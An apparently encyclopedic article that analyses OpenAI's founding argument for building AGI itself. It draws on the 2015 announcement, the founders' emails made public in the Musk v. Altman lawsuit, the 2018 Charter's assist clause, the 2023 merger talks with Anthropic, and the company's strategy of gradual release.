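# OpenAI's founding rationale for building AGI itself

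## Why the founders wanted to build AGI: the 2015 announcement and their private emails

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher whom Musk had recruited from Google, directed the research. They thought advanced AI might be extremely dangerous, but decided to build it because, roughly, they believed that somebody would build it anyway, most likely Google, and that the world would be safer if a better-intentioned group built it first.

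The founders wanted to build what is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled meaning. In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A draft that Altman showed Musk on 2 April 2018 referred to "creative work", so the published version sets a broader test. Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Musk, testifying in 2026, used a looser definition, AI "as smart as any human". In 2015 the founders mostly wrote "human-level AI" or "general AI" and did not define either term carefully.

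Google looked close to unbeatable at the time. Demis Hassabis had founded the AI lab DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 for a reported $400–650 million (Digitpatrox, *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*). Musk told the court that Google then had all the money, computers and talent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead.

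### The announcement of 11 December 2015

Brockman and Sutskever signed the founding announcement, which Conn (2015) reproduced the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. They argued that AI has often surprised its own researchers, so nobody can say when human-level AI will come within reach. When it arrives, they wrote, it could do enormous good, or enormous damage if people build or use it badly. They therefore thought it would be important to have a leading research institution that can "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". OpenAI hoped to become that institution, and as a nonprofit it would owe nothing to shareholders.

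The founders did not explain in the announcement why an institution that cares about a good outcome for all should also be a *leading* developer, when it could study safety or lobby governments instead. They did not mention Google either. Part of the explanation is that they wrote the announcement to recruit. Musk told Altman three days earlier that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent, and Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that would collaborate widely. A public fight with Google, the largest employer of AI researchers, would not have helped.

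The size of the pledge was also partly a signal. The announcement named nine donors, including Musk, Altman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, who had committed a total of $1 billion. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Altman and Brockman had planned on $100 million, but Musk objected that this would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending" and offered to cover whatever others didn't. According to OpenAI's account in Fortune (2024), Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million and the other donors gave a combined total of over $90 million.

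One phrase in the announcement has changed since. In Conn's copy the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Popular Science's *New 'OpenAI' Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* quoted the same words at the launch. The copy now on the site of OpenAI (2015) reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". So safety was originally the limit on how widely to spread AI, and the present sentence has no limit. When and why OpenAI cut the word is unclear. The opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman drafted on 8 December had no safety limit either, so the qualifier seems to have gone in late. (This edit is separate from the one that Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, described, in which OpenAI dropped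 "safely" from its mission statement.)

### What the emails are worth as evidence

The founders argued more bluntly in private. Most of their correspondence became public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission. He lost the case in May 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, lists the emails by date.

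Two hostile parties chose which letters to release. OpenAI (2024) published one batch under the headline "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit". Its commentary on a letter from September 2017 quotes the passages critical of Musk but omits the passage critical of Altman, which appears only in the full text below. Black bars cover some paragraphs entirely. Some matters were also kept out of the emails. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that he preferred not to discuss fundraising or hardware by email. The writers also had their own aims. When Altman wrote to Musk in 2015, he wanted Musk's money and name.

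The emails are therefore good evidence of the reasons the founders gave one another, but weaker evidence of their actual motives. The evidence for the Google motive is stronger than for most of the others, because Musk and Altman, who disagreed in court about nearly everything, both described Google as part of why the company was founded.

### 2015 and 2016: someone other than Google

In the earliest email in the archive, dated 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would hold the technology for the world through a nonprofit, give researchers start-up-like pay and aggressively support all regulation.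 Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

A month later Altman proposed that the laboratory try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology. Five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all". Neither man mentioned the tension between empowering individuals and leaving the unclear decisions to five wealthy men.

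The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an October 2015 email in which Altman suggested a Safety Board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent before releasing any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. That month Musk suggested the name "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

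Musk attributes the founders' distrust of Google to a quarrel with Larry Page, its co-founder. According to his testimony in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. This is Musk's own account, given eleven years later in his own lawsuit, and Altman's email of May 2015 doesn't mention Page. The fear of Hassabis is better supported. Digitpatrox reports that Brockman, who was on the other side of the case, testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis and once opened a dinner by asking whether Hassabis was evil.

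Hassabis is hard to cast as a villain, because he soon raised a safety objection to OpenAI's plan. When the laboratory launched, Musk argued publicly that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, as The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* records. On 2 January 2016 he forwarded to his colleagues an email warning that open-sourcing AI was no panacea for the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. The archive redacts the sender's name, but trial reporting identifies him as Hassabis. The email linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander from 17 December 2015.

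Sutskever replied within the hour. He said the essay concerned a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in months or less. If that happens, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe one. Sutskever didn't dispute this, and said that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was right in the short and possibly the medium term, because it would help with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup".

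In effect, this granted Alexander's point but postponed acting on it. It also left open how a laboratory could tell that it was close enough to human-level AI to stop publishing, when OpenAI's founding announcement had just called the date hard to predict. And it undercut Musk's public argument, because sharing only the products of AI while keeping the science private doesn't give people the power to check whoever holds the AI. OpenAI's public wording shifted in the same direction. In December 2015 the founders wanted AI itself distributed evenly, but OpenAI (2016), setting out its technical goals that June, promised to spread "AI's benefits". The policy wasn't secret, though, since an early OpenAI mission page told readers to expect formal processes for keeping some technologies private for safety reasons.

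In February 2016 Musk said that DeepMind probably had a more than 10% chance of "creating a deep mind" within two or three years, and that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Three days later, in an exchange about salaries, he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that if it won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

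### 2017 and 2018: compute and control

In early 2016 Sutskever still thought that ideas mattered most and massive computing clusters mattered less. By the summer of 2017 he had changed his mind. In a letter of 12 July, in *OpenAI Email Archives*, he argued that the old, simple idea of neural networks had been right all along and had lacked only the hardware. He wrote that breakthroughs come from models that take seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of experiments that run longer. The speed of the available computers therefore limits what anyone can discover.

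OpenAI had 600 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train neural networks). Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had around 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, with exponential growth after that. The 5,000 would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million a year to run, and he thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware in all. His aims went well beyond creating a counterweight to Google. He wanted OpenAI to have the best AI results every year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Some of the urgency came from forecasts that proved wrong, such as his expectation that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

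The founders needed investors to pay for hardware on this scale, so that summer they began to negotiate a for-profit company and had to settle who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and what he called unequivocal initial control, which he said would change quickly. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, because they didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. Musk ended the talks nine minutes after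 they sent the email.

In what is probably the letter's most revealing line, two of OpenAI's leaders admitted that "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success" because doing so had seemed hubristic. They had founded the laboratory nearly two years earlier on the premise that it mattered who held AGI, yet they had barely asked what would happen if they held it themselves.

In January 2018 Musk told his colleagues that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member whom Musk had since hired away to Tesla, argued that OpenAI could not match Google's resources. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, and that was a small sum next to its parent company's profits. Google could copy any published algorithm almost at once and run it at a scale OpenAI could not afford. A laboratory that kept publishing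 but could not seriously compete might therefore be "making things worse" and helping Google for free. Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his own employer, so he had a stake in the proposal, but his argument about Google doesn't depend on it.

Musk left the board in February 2018. On 26 December he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google at 0%, "Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He wrote that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately, and that humanity's future was otherwise "in the hands of Demis". OpenAI blacked out the name when it released the email, but PC Gamer quotes it from the trial exhibit. The forecast was conditional, and OpenAI went on to raise the billions, though people sometimes cite the 0% as a famously bad forecast.

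### The argument in four steps

None of the founders set the argument out formally. Assembled from the announcement and the letters, it goes something like this:

1. People will build AGI whatever OpenAI does.
2. It matters a great deal who builds it first.
3. A nonprofit newcomer would behave better with it than Google would.
4. The newcomer's entry would not make the race so much more dangerous as to cancel the gain.

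Altman asserted that AGI was inevitable but gave no argument for this, at least in the surviving emails. Perhaps humanity as a whole could stop, but the first step of his reasoning needed only the narrower claim that OpenAI's staying out would not have stopped Google, which is true. His reasoning is weaker on timing, because the arrival date of even an inevitable technology can change. If safety research takes years, a new laboratory that brings the date forward does harm even when it changes nothing else. Regulation was the obvious way to delay AGI, and the founders considered it. Musk testified that he raised his fears with President Obama in 2015, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). But Altman planned to hold back a public letter on regulation until the laboratory was running.

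The founders relied on two views of whether it matters who builds AGI first, and the two don't fit together well. In one, a small lead keeps growing. Wang reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead. In the other, which Brockman drafted in March 2016 for a magazine's fact checker, many agents of about equal ability keep any one bad actor in check. If leads grow this way, everything depends on the winner's goodwill, and the winner may decide not to provide "individual empowerment". But nobody needs to be first if abilities stay roughly equal, so staying close behind Google would have been enough.

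Both views also assume that the builder can shape what the AI does. In court, Musk compared AGI to a very smart child whose parents cannot control it once it grows up but can raise it to be honest and good. If nobody knows how to do even that, it hardly matters who builds AGI. Brockman made this point in a January 2018 email about safety and racing.

The evidence that the nonprofit behaved better is mixed. The strongest evidence for it is the September 2017 letter, in which Sutskever and Brockman risked a deal that stood to benefit them greatly because it gave one man too much power. But in the same letter they admitted that the thought of a financial return two or three years away had been driving their decisions. Musk doubted the nonprofit form from the start. In November 2015 he thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would be better, and in December 2016, in an email that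 The Verge lists, he wrote that the nonprofit might have been the wrong move because the "sense of urgency is not as high". This was a strange complaint, since OpenAI's selling point was that it wouldn't be in a hurry for money, but it points to a real problem. OpenAI needed capital on Google's scale to balance Google, and investors who provide that much usually want the incentives that the nonprofit was meant to avoid. OpenAI later changed its structure to try to solve this problem.

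In 2015, the founders said the least about how OpenAI would affect the race to build AGI. Their emails show how competition with DeepMind led to more competition. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing massive counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000–200,000 a year. Musk's rule was to always overestimate competitors. That may be prudent in business, but if two labs both follow it, each will move faster than the other's actual progress warrants. According to Digitpatrox, by early 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to both Musk and OpenAI, was urging Musk to find a way to slow Hassabis down.

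Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Critics see this as a flaw in the founding argument, because anyone who trusts the current leaders less than themselves has the same reason to enter, however many labs already exist. Musk is the clearest example. He testified that the only way to keep AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people trying to make money on it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, as Axios reported. With the jury out of the room, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that despite these risks he was creating a company "in the exact same space".

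The founders' defenders reply that one unchallenged leader would have been worse. If Google had been alone in the lead, a few executives might have decided how the whole world used AGI, and no rival could have offered researchers or governments an alternative. This is a serious argument, but nobody can test it, because we can't know whether Google without a challenger would have kept its advances to itself or developed AGI more slowly.

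Which side is right depends mostly on how hard it is to make AGI safe. If it is fairly easy, the main danger is concentrated power and extra laboratories help, but if it is very hard, the main danger is haste, which each new laboratory adds to. The founders wrote often about concentrated power in their emails but little about haste until 2018, when Brockman wrote his January email and OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a safer project that came close to AGI first.

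## The 2018 Charter and its promise to stop competing and assist

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. Most of it commits the company to very little, but in the assist clause OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI said it made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for adequate safety precautions.

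The founders' emails consist mostly of reasons and hopes, which are hard to hold anyone to. Under the assist clause, OpenAI breaks its word if a stated condition is met and it keeps competing. It is surprisingly hard to say what would meet that condition, even though the clause should be the easiest part of the founding rationale to test.

### Leading the field and standing aside

The clause is in some tension with the Charter's principle of technical leadership. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's impact on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". But it also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI.

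A defender can reconcile competing with the promise to assist by arguing that OpenAI races partly so that its help would be worth having. A laboratory that is years behind has little to offer the leader, whereas one at the frontier could bring experienced researchers, computers and safety techniques that work on current systems. But to stay at the frontier, OpenAI has to take investors' money and hire people who want to win, and both groups then have reasons to resist standing aside. Competing also makes the race closer, which makes it harder to say that anyone else is ahead.

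OpenAI did not explain in the Charter why advocacy would be insufficient. Governments probably pay more attention to people who build the technology. But in January 2018 Brockman had described another way to influence them. He wanted OpenAI to give governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice", because he had often heard that they mistrusted recommendations from certain companies (the names are redacted). A nonprofit some way behind the frontier could give such advice, perhaps more credibly than a company with a product to protect.

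### Where the clause came from

Brockman made that remark in an email of 31 January 2018, which *OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces. Musk had just told his colleagues that OpenAI was failing, and Brockman answered with a plan for growth: custom AI hardware, a massive data centre, and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the beginning of 2017. He also listed what OpenAI must do to keep the moral high ground, which he called its biggest tool. He wrote that OpenAI should put more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." It should also communicate a "better red than dead" outlook. People who preferred communist rule to nuclear war used that slogan in the Cold War, so Brockman meant, roughly, that OpenAI would rather lose to a rival than destroy the world in a close race.

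This is about half of the assist clause, because Brockman wanted OpenAI to be willing to lose but didn't propose helping the winner. He also probably expected OpenAI to give up little by keeping the promise. In the same email he wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years, and anyone who believes that will not expect many rivals to deserve help.

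The draft that Altman sent Musk on 2 April, a week before the planned release, already had the clause's final wording, apart from hyphens and a numeral. Musk replied within the hour, "Sounds fine". If anyone at OpenAI argued over the wording, they did so earlier and outside the emails that the court case made public.

The best evidence about who wanted the clause points to Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time and now runs Anthropic. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on his notes for a 2026 New Yorker article about Altman. According to Tech Brew's summary of their reporting, the notes show that Amodei advocated a "merge and assist" clause. He may not have drafted it, and his notes are not a neutral record, because he later fell out badly with Altman.

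In March 2019, a year after the Charter, OpenAI told investors that its promise to assist could include a merger, although the word "merge" does not appear in the Charter. OpenAI was creating a capped-profit company, a new structure that limited how much investors could earn. In a draft announcement of the company, it described itself as "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if investors received reduced payouts or none. Investors had to sign an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first.

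### Microsoft's veto

Microsoft then negotiated a much larger investment, which OpenAI announced in July 2019. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Farrow and Marantz's reporting on the negotiations. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

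Eighty per cent seems too high, because OpenAI could stop competing without a merger and could still publish its methods, lend researchers or run a rival's experiments on its own machines. But the veto meant that the strongest form of help would need the consent of an investor that stood to lose a lot from it. OpenAI had adopted the capped-profit structure only months earlier and had promised that investors could not put their returns ahead of the Charter.

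(The veto was separate from another odd term in the Microsoft partnership, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced the wording of that term over the years and found that it appeared to end in April 2026.)

### What the condition requires

The clause applies only if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", or name anyone to decide whether a project qualified. In 2018 the project most likely to be ahead was DeepMind. Seven months before the Charter, Brockman and Sutskever had shared Musk's fear of a dictatorship under Hassabis, so they seem very unlikely to have judged DeepMind value-aligned. If they did not, OpenAI was free to keep competing with the only rival the clause could plausibly have covered.

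The word "project" is also vague and could presumably cover a government programme, since Brockman had sketched OpenAI's future in July 2017 as a nonprofit, then a for-profit company, then a "Government project (when: ??)". OpenAI disclosed the sketch in its 2024 timeline.

OpenAI was more precise about how close a project had to be. It left the details to "case-by-case agreements", but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In early 2018, the people involved did not see this as a remote prospect. Brockman had found that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. Two weeks after the Charter came out, Zilis told Musk that people at the company were worried AGI would come sooner than they had thought, because OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota was improving so rapidly.

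Whether a laboratory meets the trigger depends on what "success" means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and that three laboratories are equally likely to be first. If success means being first, each laboratory has a 20% chance and none meets the trigger. If success means reaching AGI at all within the two years, each laboratory's chance depends on how closely the three outcomes are linked. If they are independent, each laboratory has only about a 26% chance (since 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 is about 0.4, the chance that all three fail). If the three always succeed or fail together, each has a 60% chance.

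| What "success" means (invented numbers) | Each laboratory's chance | Trigger met? |
|---|---|---|
| Being first | 20% | By none |
| Reaching AGI at all, independent efforts | about 26% | By none |
| Reaching AGI at all, all succeed or fail together | 60% | By all three |

Real laboratories are somewhere between independent and fully linked, probably nearer to linked, because they buy similar chips and copy one another's methods.

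Neither reading works well. If success means being first, a laboratory needs more than half of the total probability to itself. When the field's chance is 60%, this means the leader must be the likely winner in at least five out of six of the cases in which anybody wins (0.5 ÷ 0.6 is 83%). So OpenAI would have to stand aside only when one rival was far in front, and that is when there is least of a race to stop. In the neck-and-neck finish that Brockman feared, no laboratory would qualify. If success means reaching AGI at all, several laboratories can qualify at once, OpenAI among them, and the words "before we do" have to settle the matter. OpenAI didn't say what it would do if a rival were level with it. (If two level laboratories both adopted the clause and both thought the other slightly ahead, each would have to stop work and assist the other.)

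The board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would presumably make these judgements. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, reports that nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine would have to decide, as directors of a charity, whether to wind down a business they also oversee.

### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI's board came closest to helping a rival in November 2023, just after it fired Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) reported, citing two people briefed on the matter, that the board had asked Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging the two companies. He declined both.

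*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains a fuller account, given under oath in October 2025 by Sutskever, who was on the board. He said the proposal came on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing. Helen Toner, another director, told the board about it, and the directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks lasted "extremely briefly". He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", especially Toner.

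Parts of this account are uncertain because Sutskever did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her, and could not say what the obstacles were. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he had little obvious reason to invent the talks, and Reuters had reported contact two years before he testified.

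The merger proposal was a poor test of the clause. The directors urgently needed a chief executive, and Palazzolo reported at the time, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, that they raised a merger as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to take the job. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he opposed the merger, he said "I just didn't want to" and mentioned neither the Charter nor who was closer to AGI.

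The episode tells us more about whether anyone could carry out the promise. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. Something like her answer follows from the Charter, extreme as it sounds, since a mission that others can fulfil doesn't depend on OpenAI's survival. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but that his answer at the time was "definitely 'No'". Within days the board agreed to resign and reinstate Altman. A board that invoked the clause would face the same executives and staff, with far more money at stake.

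To apply the clause, directors would have to compare OpenAI with its rivals and sometimes conclude in a rival's favour, but they may also find it hard to say that a rival is safer. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member, and at one point he supported removing her.

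### Has anything triggered the clause?

In June 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started". Farrow and Marantz noted in 2026 that, under the Charter, this was arguably the point at which OpenAI might stop competing with other companies and start working with them. Altman's remark suggests that AGI is close, but the clause also requires a rival to be closer to AGI than OpenAI is, and the post gives no evidence of that.

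By December 2026 the case is stronger, at least on timing. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, as Digg reported in November. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* the same month that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. None of these milestones matches the Charter's definition of AGI, but the last is harder to reach than the Charter's AGI, and the Charter's two-year window would run to the end of 2028. A better-than-even chance that *somebody* succeeds in that time now looks like a fairly ordinary forecast.

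It is much less clear that anybody is ahead. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*, reported that OpenAI said it had overtaken Anthropic when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Lee, in Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, with Anthropic ahead on software. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Epoch scored the new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, up from 166. Within a week, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly drawn level. Later that month Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, though they thought it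 was bad at software engineering.

Even if the field had an 80% chance of reaching AGI by the end of 2028, Anthropic would need more than five-eighths of that probability to have a better-than-even chance of being first. Two months of swapping places with OpenAI don't support such a large lead. If success means reaching AGI at all, Anthropic may well qualify, but if it does, so does OpenAI. Public scores are an imperfect guide because the leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released, so Anthropic could have a large enough private lead to meet the condition without OpenAI knowing.

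OpenAI could therefore answer its critics by saying that nobody is ahead of it and that benchmark scores are not AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is decent evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, but weaker evidence about the next two years, which is the period the suggested trigger concerns. OpenAI could also dispute that Anthropic is value-aligned, and the Charter gives outsiders no way to settle the question. But that argument would be awkward, because Anthropic's chief executive was the clause's best-documented advocate. OpenAI could also say that it has moved on from the promise, which its April 2026 principles leave out, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

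So OpenAI probably hasn't broken its promise as the clause is worded, but the danger the clause was meant to prevent has arrived anyway. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opened by saying that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the two companies' intense rivalry.

A joint slowdown makes more sense for evenly matched competitors than one of them dropping out to help another, because nobody has to decide who is winning. The laboratories began to discuss a slowdown in 2026. Amodei wrote in an essay that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for a waiver, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026)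 reported that on 18 September four consumers sued those companies and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs based their complaint on public statements and did not allege that the safety concerns were fake.

The suit also bears on the assist clause, because the law at issue, section 1 of the Sherman Act, targets agreements that restrain trade. A company can usually leave a market on its own, but in the Charter OpenAI planned to work out its exit in agreements with the rival it was helping. Even much smaller kinds of help have proved difficult. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies got as far as contracts on a plan to test each other's models before the deal collapsed.

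## Gradual release as a safety strategy: the 2023 plan and the record since

On 24 February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI gave a second reason for building AGI itself. The founders had argued that somebody would build AGI anyway and that it mattered who did. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman added that it matters how suddenly AGI arrives, and that a developer can make the change gradual by releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems. A company can only release powerful systems if it has them, so on this view OpenAI should be at the frontier even if Google is perfectly trustworthy. But a rival can easily spoil the plan by building something much more powerful in secret, which can make the change sudden for everyone.

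### How gradual release is supposed to make AGI safer

Under the plan, OpenAI releases a system well short of AGI, which Altman defined there as AI "generally smarter than humans". People use it in ways its developers didn't foresee, and OpenAI finds faults and misuse while they can still do little damage. Governments get time to regulate AI, and everyone else gets time to work out what they want from it. OpenAI then uses what it has learned to build and release a stronger system, and repeats the process. OpenAI wrote that this would minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which nobody can undo the first serious mistake or learn from it. Altman preferred learning from releases to planning in advance because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

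He also argued that safety research needs powerful models, writing that "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." If he is right, a laboratory that stays well behind the frontier out of caution can't do the most useful safety work. He planned to have AI systems help people check the work of more complex ones. He thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, though he expected the final stages to go quickly even if the start was slow.

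Altman attached conditions to all this. OpenAI would grow more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and independent auditors would examine new systems before release. Later, it might be important to have outside reviews before training began, and for the most advanced laboratories to agree limits on how fast they increased the compute for new models. If releases started to do more harm than good, for example by speeding up an unsafe race, OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". He gave no numbers and named no judge for any of these conditions, and the only deadline was a promise to say more about audits later that year. (He also cited the assist clause, the cap on profits and the nonprofit's control of the company as safeguards. OpenAI has since added a notice that this account of its structure is out of date.)

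### GPT-2 and the origins of the idea

OpenAI first tried a form of gradual release in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model because people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a much smaller version instead, and called the decision an experiment that it wasn't sure was right. In May it named the approach "staged release", which meant publishing the models from smallest to largest and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

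OpenAI's researchers learned things between the stages of GPT-2's release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model, and it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so holding the model back could delay access to the technology by months at most. OpenAI also couldn't take back a model it had published. It later kept its main models on its own servers, so it could withdraw a faulty one.

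OpenAI now tells this story differently. In OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, the company said that it used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from toy problems to changing the world. If that were so, developers could only practise for the moment by treating weak systems with "outsized caution", as OpenAI had treated GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make each system safe is to learn from the one before. It calls this iterative deployment. (The view wasn't new in 2025, since Altman had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" in the 2023 post.)

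Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He argued that OpenAI released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each stage, so it was already doing what it now recommends, and that the caution was not excessive (Wccftech, *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company*). Altman (2026) partly agreed in *Our principles*, where he called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. They may both be right, because a precaution can be reasonable at the time even if the danger never comes. The dispute matters because a company that regards its past caution as a mistake will probably ask for more evidence of danger before it slows down again.

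### Starting early to avoid a jump

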